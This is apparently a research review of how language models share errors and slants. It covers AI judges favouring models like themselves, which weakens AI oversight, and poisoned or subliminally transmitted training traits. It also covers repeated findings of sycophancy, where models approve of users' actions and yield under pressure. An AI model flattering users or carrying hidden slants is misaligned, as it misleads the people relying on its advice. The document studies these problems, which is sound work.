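Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They excluded the other questions because two good models will agree on most questions by both being right.

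Each question on the first leaderboard had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly at random would pick the same option 33 per cent of the time. When both models in a real pair were wrong, they picked the same option 60 per cent of the time on average. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, random agreement would be 13 per cent, and the real pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time.

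The researchers then examined which pairs of models were most alike. On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while both models being one standard deviation above average in accuracy added more than 13. On the second leaderboard, a shared company mattered about as much as accuracy. A user who consults the two best systems from different companies may therefore get less variety than they expect. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

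The comparison with chance overstates how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who don't know the capital of Australia tend to say Sydney, and hardly anyone says Darwin, so two people can make the same mistake without having learned it from the same source. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing each pair with how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. This shows whether two models are unusually similar, but it also discounts the mistakes that nearly all models make, which a panel is least able to catch.

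Multiple-choice tests can also make models seem more alike than they are, since a model that is guessing may favour a particular letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options on a benchmark and found that some errors depended on the letter rather than the question. This was the largest pattern among 24 models, apart from overall skill. But it depended on one very small model, so it probably explains little of the agreement among stronger ones.

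Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which twenty firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1 per cent would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been poorly qualified, which twenty human recruiters would also have noticed. But when one model underrates an applicant, the next firm's model may make the same mistake.

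### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. It compares how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong, with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would do so:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

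Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right. If their answers were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, of the questions. Both would be wrong on 4 per cent, and on a third of those they would choose the same wrong option, which adds 1.3 points. Chance agreement is therefore 65.3 per cent. If the models actually agree on 75 per cent of the questions, their similarity score is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A score of 0 means they agree only as often as their accuracy implies, and a negative score means they agree less often than that.

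The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice. Suppose one model gives answer A 51 per cent and answer B 49 per cent, and another gives the reverse. Comparing only their final answers would show complete disagreement. Goel and colleagues would record about 50 per cent agreement, the chance that two answers drawn from those probabilities would match.

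The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and used the measure to compare each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks and in the separate subjects within them. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity than easy ones, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key might explain part of the measured similarity between models' errors. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 30 of them. If two weak models each miss 400 questions, the faulty 30 have little effect. If two excellent models each miss 50, including the 30 that they answered correctly but were marked wrong on, at least 60 per cent of each model's recorded errors are identical to the other's. As models improve, faulty questions make up a larger share of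 their recorded errors, so measured similarity can rise even if the models' real mistakes have nothing in common.

### AI judges favour models like themselves

A user can also ask one model to check another's work. Developers do this constantly because human graders are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues show that when the two models share errors, the judging model accepts wrong answers it would have given itself, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks them down for right answers to questions it would have got wrong.

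Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. Some of that was fair, because the more similar models were often more accurate, but a moderate correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and marks remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small model from its own family as 71 per cent correct and a larger model from Meta as 67 per cent correct, although Meta's model had scored 10 points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test.

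People already knew that models tend to favour their own answers, and the usual remedy was to use a judge from another company. These results suggest that this only partly solves the problem, because the outside judge may miss the same mistakes. The evidence is a correlation, though, and proving that similarity causes the favouritism would require making a judge less similar to other models without making it worse. Nobody has a good way to do that.

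### How many independent votes a panel contains

Kohli studied nine AI systems from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each system read pairs of sentences and said whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a system as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of them. The nine systems were equivalent to about 2.2 independent advisers.

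Many such pairs have no clear answer. Suppose the first sentence is "A man is playing guitar on a stage" and the second is "A musician is performing for an audience". Some people will say that the second follows, while others will object that the first doesn't mention an audience. Kohli chose a third of the pairs from those that had divided people most, so an "error" was often a reasonable minority view. If all nine systems read more strictly than most people do, they would seem to share a mistake. There is some sign of this. In the cases where all nine disagreed with the majority, about half of their labels were contradictions that most people had not seen.

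Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared mistakes. On the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of the people had agreed, the effective number of independent advisers rose only to about 2.7. Kohli also tested the nine systems on RewardBench, which has a fixed answer key and in which they had to pick the better of two replies to a request. On that test, they were worth about 2.0 independent advisers.

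For comparison, Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent advisers, roughly twice the figure for the AI systems. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels for each pair from the hundred that people had given. The estimate therefore describes ten strangers, and ten colleagues with the same training might answer much more alike. The test also favours people, because their majority defines the right answer. If most people make the same mistake about a pair, their answer is still counted as correct, and any AI system that disagrees is counted as wrong.

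Choosing systems from different companies helped very little. The three most similar pairs each combined systems from different companies, and the closest pair, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best system from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.9. Asking the systems to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a later RewardBench test of six leading models from the GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini families. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.44, the same as Kohli found on that benchmark, and the six models were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges. Errors were about as strongly correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among the Gemini models (0.40).

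The same study also tested open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained numbers so that anyone can run them. The average correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07, much lower than among the leading models. Under the effective-number formula, one judge of each kind would be worth about 1.9 independent judges (2 / 1.07), as many as all six leading models together.

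That calculation is too generous, because the formula assumes equally accurate judges and the open-weight ones were worse. The difference in accuracy also explains part of the low correlation. If one judge is wrong 10 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, their errors can't have a correlation above about 0.51, even if the weaker judge is wrong every time the better one is. Still, 0.07 is far below that limit. A user who already has one leading model may learn more from a somewhat weaker system of a different kind than from a second leading one.

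### Forecasts and estimates

A correlation can also be high for reasons that have little to do with shared misconceptions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already settled. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome set to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70 per cent has an error of −0.3 if the event happens and +0.7 if it doesn't. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three models work like a single oracle with some noise.

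A forecaster's error is the forecast minus the outcome. When two forecasters predict the same events, the shared outcomes alone can make their errors highly correlated. If both say 50 per cent every time, each has an error of −0.5 when the event happens and +0.5 when it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of exactly 1, even though their forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

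Suppose each forecaster privately tosses a coin before every question and says 40 or 60 per cent depending on how it lands. Their forecasts are independent. If half of the events happen, the shared outcome adds 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's error, and the coin adds only 0.01. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.25 / 0.26, or 0.96.

Spiro's figure correctly implies that averaging the three forecasts would reduce their squared error very little, because no average can remove the uncertainty about the event. But the same could be true of forecasts by three people who had never met. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research on other questions. A fair comparison would apply the same formula to individual people's forecasts of these 568 events.

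All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. Some of their error was also avoidable, since the combined forecast of Metaculus users had about half the average squared error of the best model. However, the users could follow the news and the models could not.

Spiro also found that the models' lean varied by subject much as Metaculus users' lean did before ChatGPT appeared. If that pattern holds, the models may be poor at correcting mistakes their users already make. But the comparison covered only five subjects, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions.

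*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. The errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Some of this correlation could arise because the models' errors on each question are measured against the same true value, but the models still erred on the same questions in the same direction after the analysis accounted for how errors vary with the size of the quantity.

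An audit of the answer key flagged 5.5 per cent of the questions as possibly faulty. Removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5 per cent, so errors in the key were not the main cause. This result is reassuring for small models, which make many real mistakes, but faulty questions could matter much more for the strongest models.

### Polling that failed

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that a panel of AI systems that share errors did not reliably give better answers than one system alone. The researchers asked five open-weight models yes-or-no questions about common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and future events. Each model usually answered every question 25 times, so the panel had up to 125 votes per question.

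The researchers counted the votes in several ways, including a plain majority and a majority weighted by the models' stated confidence. They also tried a rule that chooses whichever answer gets more votes than the voters predicted. Among people, this rule can find the right answer even when only a minority knows it. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people may say yes. The few who know it is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outvoted, so "no" gets more votes than predicted. With the models, the rule was usually wrong on the expert questions, and the opposite answer would have been right 80 per cent of the time. On the other questions, choosing the opposite did no better than chance, so a user couldn't have known when to reverse the rule.

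Some of these results are weaker evidence than they look. The panel answered only 5.7 per cent of the expert questions correctly, but there were just 35 of them, and they came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers had screened out questions that leading models could answer. This screening makes models seem to fail together.

The questions about future events show even less about shared errors. Each model alone was right about half the time, and a majority vote among advisers who do no better than chance is also no better than chance, even if their errors are completely independent.

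The common-sense results are strange because one model's individual answers were right 62.5 per cent of the time, but its majority answer was right on only 38.9 per cent of the questions. This could happen if the model was right nearly every time on the questions where its majority answer was right, and about two times in five on the rest. An error in collecting the answers could also explain it.

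The researchers also tested the models on questions with no right answer. They showed them 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each one. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, scoring as high as 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scale allows for each model's general preference for certain letters, so these pairs must have reacted to the strings in similar ways, perhaps by picking a letter that appeared in them. Shared knowledge can't explain this agreement, so models that don't know an answer may still guess alike, although the test can't show how often this happens with real questions.

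*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested polling with more recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5 per cent right, while a majority vote of all fifteen got 84.3 per cent. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

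At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but if fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time. The figure is therefore very weak evidence for the conclusion Manrique and colleagues draw from it, that the group as a whole "knows" the answer but a vote can't recover it.

A few questions were also unfair. Some depended on a document the models had not received, and one answer option gave a penalty as "thirty percent (10%)". The researchers found that the strongest models answered most alike, whichever company had made them. But the comparison included correct answers as well as wrong ones, so accurate models were bound to look similar.

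### Polling that helped

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared a panel of four models with a method developers often use, in which they ask one model the same question many times, with some randomness, and keep the most common answer. The panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each asked once. On thirty problems from a 2024 mathematics contest for strong school students, the panel got 70 per cent right, while Qwen3-235B alone got 43 per cent right with 32 attempts at each problem.

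Part of this gap may reflect better models on the panel. To isolate the effect of variety, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated answers from single models of the same average accuracy. The mixed panels still did better by 12 to 17 percentage points, or only four or five problems out of thirty. The advantage almost disappeared on the 2025 contest and on graduate-level science questions.

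As expected, the more closely related the models were, the more their errors were correlated. The correlation was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for three Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 for models from different developers. By the effective-number formula, four answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.3 independent answers, and four from different developers to about 1.7. So Liu's panel gained from variety even though its members' errors were more correlated than those of Kohli's nine models, which had an average correlation of 0.39.

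*Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit for numerical estimates. Three older models were shown photographs and asked to estimate a person's weight, an object's weight or a product's price. The middle of the three estimates was closer to the truth than 68 per cent of individual guesses, while repeated guesses from a single model added little. Different biases helped in at least one case, where two models underestimated a person's weight and the third overestimated it. Some of the benefit is automatic, though, because the middle of three estimates can never be the worst of them.

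These studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they compare panels with different things. The fifteen models in the Colombian test were right 74.6 per cent of the time on average. Their vote beat that average by almost 10 points, and only four of the models did better alone. Kohli's panel also beat its average member, by 72.0 to 67.5 per cent, and roughly matched its best. Liu's panel easily beat one model asked repeatedly, but Liu concedes that a vote won't beat the strongest member when the others are much weaker.

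A panel is therefore most useful to someone who doesn't know which system is best. This is common because the best system can change with the task. In Kohli's study, an Alibaba model did best on one set of sentence pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on another, scoring 84.2 per cent to the panel's 77.7. A user who has checked the systems' records on similar questions may do better by following the strongest one and using the others to look for mistakes.

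### When agreement is a sign of truth

A vote is no use when every member of the panel gives the same wrong answer, because the user sees only a confident consensus. Liu derives a formula for how often this should happen. It assumes that questions vary in difficulty, which makes models tend to miss the same ones, and that each question has one especially tempting wrong answer. Let k be the number of models, a their average accuracy, r their error correlation, and s the chance that a model that is wrong gives the tempting answer. Then the chance that all of them give it is

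s^k × [(1 − a)c / c] × [((1 − a)c + 1) / (c + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)c + k − 1) / (c + k − 1)], where c = 1/r − 1.

Suppose three models are each right 70 per cent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.4, so c is 1.5. The first bracket is 0.3, the chance that the first model is wrong. The second is 0.58, the chance that the second model is wrong if the first is. The third is 0.7, the chance that the third model is wrong if the other two are. Multiplying the brackets gives a 12.2 per cent chance that all three models are wrong. If a wrong model gives the tempting answer 80 per cent of the time, the chance that three wrong models all give it is 0.8³, or 0.512. The panel therefore agrees on a wrong answer on about 6.2 per cent of questions, compared with 1.4 per cent if the models' errors were independent.

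On tests with many answer options, several wrong answers may be tempting, and the formula then overestimates how often models agree on a wrong answer. For four models on one ten-option test, it predicted 41 per cent, but the actual figure was 14 per cent. To correct this, Liu measured how often models chose each of the common wrong answers and replaced s^k with the sum of those shares, each raised to the power k. This lowered the prediction to 15.5 per cent.

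Here is how often Liu's four models actually agreed, and what their agreement was worth:

| Subject | All four agreed | Right when all four agreed | All four gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.4% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| 2024 mathematics contest | 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
| 2025 mathematics contest | 20.0% | 100% | 0% |
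| Olympiad problems | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

A user could misread the last column. The models all gave the same wrong answer to only 3 per cent of the graduate science questions, but they agreed on so few of those questions that almost a quarter of their unanimous answers were wrong. The perfect scores on the two contests are based on only sixteen unanimous answers in total.

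The science and general knowledge figures probably make the models look worse than they are. The panel scored 37 per cent on science and 46 per cent on general knowledge, far below what these models usually achieve, so the grading may have rejected many correct answers. Liu examined the six science questions on which all four models agreed and were marked wrong, and found that two of the answers were right but in a different format from the key. In another case, all four models gave a quantity of heat per mole, as chemists usually do, but the key gave it per gram.

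When all nine of Kohli's AI systems agreed, they matched the human majority 91 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent when they disagreed. Agreement made an answer more likely to be right, but it was much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent opinions, which would almost never have been unanimously wrong. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a later version of the Denisov-Blanch paper, goes too far as a general rule when it suggests that agreement among AI systems may be useful as a warning that a question needs checking.

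Agreement between models is stronger evidence that an answer is right when there are more ways to be wrong. A difficult mathematics problem has countless possible wrong answers, so four models that make separate mistakes will rarely give the same number. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models always agree. Such questions are therefore the least favourable setting for judging an answer by whether models agree on it, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues considered them the most favourable for polling. A user can sometimes reduce this problem by asking an open question. Two systems that are both wrong are more likely to differ on "What is the largest flood this spillway can take?" than on "Is the spillway large enough?"

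Disagreement is a more dependable signal than agreement, since two conflicting answers to the same factual question can't both be right. Liu saved money by asking two models first and consulting the other two only if the first pair disagreed. This matched the accuracy of the full panel on all five benchmarks reported, and it required the extra models on 3 per cent of the school arithmetic problems but 70 per cent of the graduate science questions. Disagreement also helped find faulty programs. When the four models' programs all behaved the same way on trial inputs, 95 per cent passed a separate set of tests, compared with 53 per cent when the programs behaved differently.

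## Whether AI systems share the same slant

Error rates on benchmarks don't show whether a second AI system would expose the first one's slant. Benchmarks score answers against a key, and there is no key for questions such as whether a minister should build a dam. Two systems could make different mistakes in arithmetic and still both lean towards large public works, or they could make the same mistakes and lean opposite ways. Whether the second system exposes the first one's slant depends on whether it leans differently, because advisers with the same slant don't correct each other, as with the engineer and the contractor who both wanted a higher dam.

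### Where slants come from

Whether two systems share a slant depends largely on what caused it:

| Cause | Example | Would a system from another developer share the slant? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping web text | Most online writing about a subject favours one side | Usually |
| Raters who reward agreeable answers | The system learns to praise the user's plan | Usually |
| Training on another model's answers | The new system copies the older one's habits | If its developer used the same source |
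| The developer's policies | Staff decide how the system should discuss abortion | Only if the policies are alike |
| Commercial interest | The system recommends its developer's own products | Not that slant, but perhaps others |
| Country and law | A government restricts criticism of its leaders | Probably not, if the developer works under another government |
| Tampered training data | Someone plants text that favours a contractor | It depends where they plant it |

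Commercial interest can give AI systems different slants or the same one. A company has no reason to make its assistant promote a rival's products, but every company gains when people enjoy a conversation and come back for another. Tampering can also affect one system or many. Someone who plants misleading pages on the public web may reach every developer that collects them, while an employee who alters one company's private training examples affects that company's system and any others trained on its answers.

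### Flattery

Flattery is the best-documented slant that AI systems share. Unlike most biases, it has no fixed direction. If a minister asks about a proposed dam, a flattering system will favour it if he does and oppose it if he doesn't. Two flattering systems will therefore tend to agree when the same person asks them both.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 AI models with advice written by people. The models approved of what the user had done 49 per cent more often. According to The Decoder, even the least flattering model approved far more often than people did. In one case The Decoder describes, someone had left their rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o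 praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues also reported results for 2,000 personal disputes in which users of an internet forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. The models took that person's side in 51 per cent of them. The forum is an imperfect standard, because its users judge strangers in public and may be harsher than a friend would be. But someone who took such a dispute to several models could easily hear from all of them that he had done nothing wrong.

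Newer systems still flatter users. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where another model played a user who wanted a particular answer. Grok 4.6 failed least often, in 26 per cent of conversations, and Gemini 3.8 Flash most often, in 64 per cent. The systems would probably fail less often in everyday conversations, because the researchers designed these to apply pressure. They also wrote two versions of each scenario, and if a DeepSeek model failed only one, they kept that one.

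Ninety-four per cent of the failures came after the system's first reply, so a user who argues with a system until it agrees learns little from its agreement. Telling the systems to put accuracy first reduced flattery in all eight, to 3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 7 per cent for Gemini, but several then tended to ignore or dismiss users' feelings.

The least flattering system is hard to choose because the tests disagree. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) compared 17 models and found sycophancy rates of 11 per cent for Google's Gemini family, 12 per cent for OpenAI's GPT family and 40 per cent for Mistral's models. Yet a Gemini model did worst in the test by Pulipaka and colleagues. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that two earlier tests ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most flattering in a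 test of whether models agree with a user's factual claims, but the least flattering in a test of whether they protect the user's self-image.

Flattering advice can still improve a decision. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people choices such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. The participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with an AI system, which offered 63 per cent more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used the AI system ended up closer together than those who decided without it. Most of the 249 researchers who made forecasts had expected the AI users to move further apart.

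The likely explanation is that even a one-sided list of arguments contains something the person had not considered. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the system more flattering, this benefit nearly disappeared. They also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these flattered about as much as the one in the experiment, with no clear trend over time. The participants were new to these problems, and someone already committed to a position, such as a minister who has been promising a dam for ten years, may be harder to persuade.

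Cheng and colleagues blame flattery partly on users, who rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to return to the system that gave them. If developers train a model on such ratings, it will learn to flatter. But Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most of the flattery was present before models were trained on preferences between answers. They examined three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. After learning to imitate example answers but before preference training, the models scored at least 92 per cent as high on flattery as they did afterwards. Preference training increased flattery in only four of nine comparisons.

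Even before they had learned to act as assistants, the three models sided with a user's stated opinion on 71 or 72 per cent of the questions in one test, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. They may have learned this from ordinary text, since people often write for readers who agree with them. Human raters could still account for some of the remaining flattery, because developers often take example answers from older assistants that people had already rated. Developers have web text, raters and copying in common, so on any of these explanations a user could expect flattery from a second company's system as well.

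### Similar answers to open questions

A system can also slant a decision by what it leaves out. If the minister asks how to protect a town from floods and every system suggests a dam, a levee or a drainage channel, he may never think of moving the lowest houses.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. To compare the answers, they used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The average similarity between answers from different models was between 71 and 82 per cent, depending on the pair of models. Models from different companies sometimes produced the same phrases when asked for a product description. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may draw on shared sources of data, or that some models may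 have learned from text written by other models, but they say the causes are unclear.

Those percentages make the models' ideas seem more alike than they are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that two answers to the same request are about 70 to 72 per cent similar even when they express different ideas. Two answers about flood protection, for example, will share many words whatever they recommend. The similarity between different models in the original study was therefore roughly 0 to 10 percentage points above what different ideas would produce. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that some excess similarity remains, but their figures for this came from repeated answers by the same model.

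A simpler count gives better evidence about models from different developers. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so human writers might also choose it often. Neither study has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from paid volunteers online, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

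A user can get somewhat more variety by asking for it. When the researchers told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid whatever most models would say, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Metaphors also differ greatly from policy options, and neither study tested whether models overlook the same options when they give advice.

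### Preference for AI-written text

People increasingly ask AI systems to compare documents, some written by other AI systems. In 2025, Laurito and colleagues published an experiment in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. All five chose the AI-written product descriptions more often than human judges did. When GPT-4 had written the product description, the models chose it 77 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for people.

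Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to test whether each model especially favored its own writing. The models chose their own descriptions only about 2 percentage points more often than expected, given each description's popularity and each model's general preference for AI-written text. That difference is small enough to be chance. The experiment would probably have detected an effect of 4 points or more, and the gap between models and people on GPT-4's product descriptions was at least 41 points. A judge from a different company would therefore have had much the same preference for AI-written text.

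This seems to conflict with the finding of Goel and colleagues that AI judges give higher marks to models similar to themselves. But those judges were marking answers to questions, where a mistake shared by the judge and the model can raise the mark, and a product description contains no answer to get wrong. The models in Laurito's experiment are also old now, and newer ones may choose differently.

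The order of the descriptions often mattered more than their content. In the runs that recorded this effect, a model typically chose the same position, first or second, in both orders for about 40 per cent of the items. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so the effect didn't create the preference for AI-written text. But a user who asks only once may get an answer that depends on which file he attached first.

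### Political and national lean

Developers' systems differ more clearly in how they treat politics, especially the politics of the developers' own countries. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. Rather than asking for an opinion directly, they then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what the description's writer probably thought of the person.

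Buyl and colleagues then compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models' answers were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models' answers were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with equality and the environment, and Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. The models date from 2024. The researchers did not try to identify the causes of these differences.

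Part of the contrast between countries comes from language, because the same model also gave different assessments in different languages. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues and found that changing the language was the most effective way to change a model's position. All nine leaned the same way on eight of the issues. But the Chinese model DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government, while most of the others took the opposite position.

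A Swiss study found much less difference between models from different countries. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss politicians answer before elections, covering subjects such as the minimum wage. The models clustered on the centre-left, and a model's country of origin did not predict its position. The leading models from different families agreed with one another more than members of the same Swiss party did.

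This doesn't refute Buyl and colleagues, because a Chinese developer has little reason to care about the Swiss minimum wage. A national slant probably appears on questions that matter to the developer's government. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) similarly places DeepSeek with the left-leaning majority on economic and social questions but apart from it on geopolitics. It finds mixed evidence on Grok, which some studies count among the left-leaning models and another calls the only right-leaning model of eight.

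Models may also vote differently from how they answer questionnaires. Barmettler gave nine leading models short official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and told them to vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always refused. The other eight had generally agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but when voting, most of them agreed more with centrist parties. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 98 per cent of the time and Grok 60 per cent. Some models may have memorised the results, since the votes had already taken place. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral's model on eight. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so they seem to have leaned against change rather than to the left or right. A user who paired either of them with GPT-5.4 would see a difference that a political questionnaire would not have predicted.

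A political slant can also affect tasks that don't call for an opinion. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that models changed the stance of people's posts when they were supposed to improve the writing and keep the meaning. One Google model made posts more favourable to feminism and to every other topic except atheism. The models' stated opinions predicted these changes only moderately well, so comparing two systems' stated opinions on a subject may not show how they would edit a report on it.

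### Hidden traits

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a slant to another through lists of numbers. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They then removed everything except the numbers and trained a "student" model on the lists. After this training, the student named cats as its favourite animal more often.

The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and the student had the same base model, meaning that both started from the same trained program. This is probably because whatever makes the teacher favour cats also slightly changes which digits it produces. Training the student on those digits shifts its internal numbers in the same direction as the teacher's, and because both started from the same program, that shift also makes the student favour cats. Training a different program on the same digits would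 have some other side effect, or none.

Later work suggests the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced it with LoRA, a training method that leaves the original model fixed and trains a small addition to it. The effect weakened when the addition was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained the whole model.

The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, the teacher model had a preference for wolves and the student was a Qwen model. The student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent when given none. The untrained model mentioned them in 9 per cent. Nief and colleagues did not study OpenAI's models, on which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't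 publish the details of the training it offers to customers.

A user who mixes systems with separate base models is therefore fairly well protected against traits that spread in this way. Systems from different companies don't always have separate bases, since two companies can adapt the same open-weight model. Plain imitation is probably a bigger risk. If a developer trains its model on flattering advice written by another developer's model, the new model can learn to flatter regardless of its base, because the flattery is in the text.

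### One policy question, two systems

Suppose a Chinese state-owned company offers to pay for and build the minister's dam in return for thirty years of income from the electricity. The minister tells an American AI system and a Chinese one that he is inclined to accept, and asks for advice. He attaches the company's proposal, which its staff wrote with AI, and a memo that his chief engineer wrote herself.

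The comparison could well reveal a national slant. The American system's answer might focus on debt and foreign control of the power supply, and the Chinese system's on the low price and the dams the company has already finished. Both answers could be accurate, but the minister can tell from the differences which facts to check, such as what the company's earlier customers ended up paying. If the Chinese system's answer also includes a warning that the terms are harsh, he should take the warning seriously, because he would expect that system to favor the company.

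He might also discover a slant that affects only one system. If someone had tampered with the American system's training data to make it favour the company, the Chinese system might still mention a lawsuit that the American one left out. He could then look up the lawsuit without deciding which system to trust.

Flattery would be much harder to see, because he told both systems what he wanted. Both may list more reasons to accept than to refuse, and he could mistake their agreement for confirmation. To check, he can start new conversations and write as someone who wants to reject the offer. If both systems now favour rejection, their earlier support was very weak evidence about the dam. One of the flattery tests that Yang and colleagues used similarly presents a quarrel from each person's side in turn, and counts a model as flattering if it tells both people that they did nothing wrong.

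The two systems may also agree that the state should own the power station. They may be right, but *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that all five models it tested leaned left on economic questions in English, Spanish and French. The minister can't tell from the agreement alone whether it reflects the merits of public ownership or a lean the systems share.

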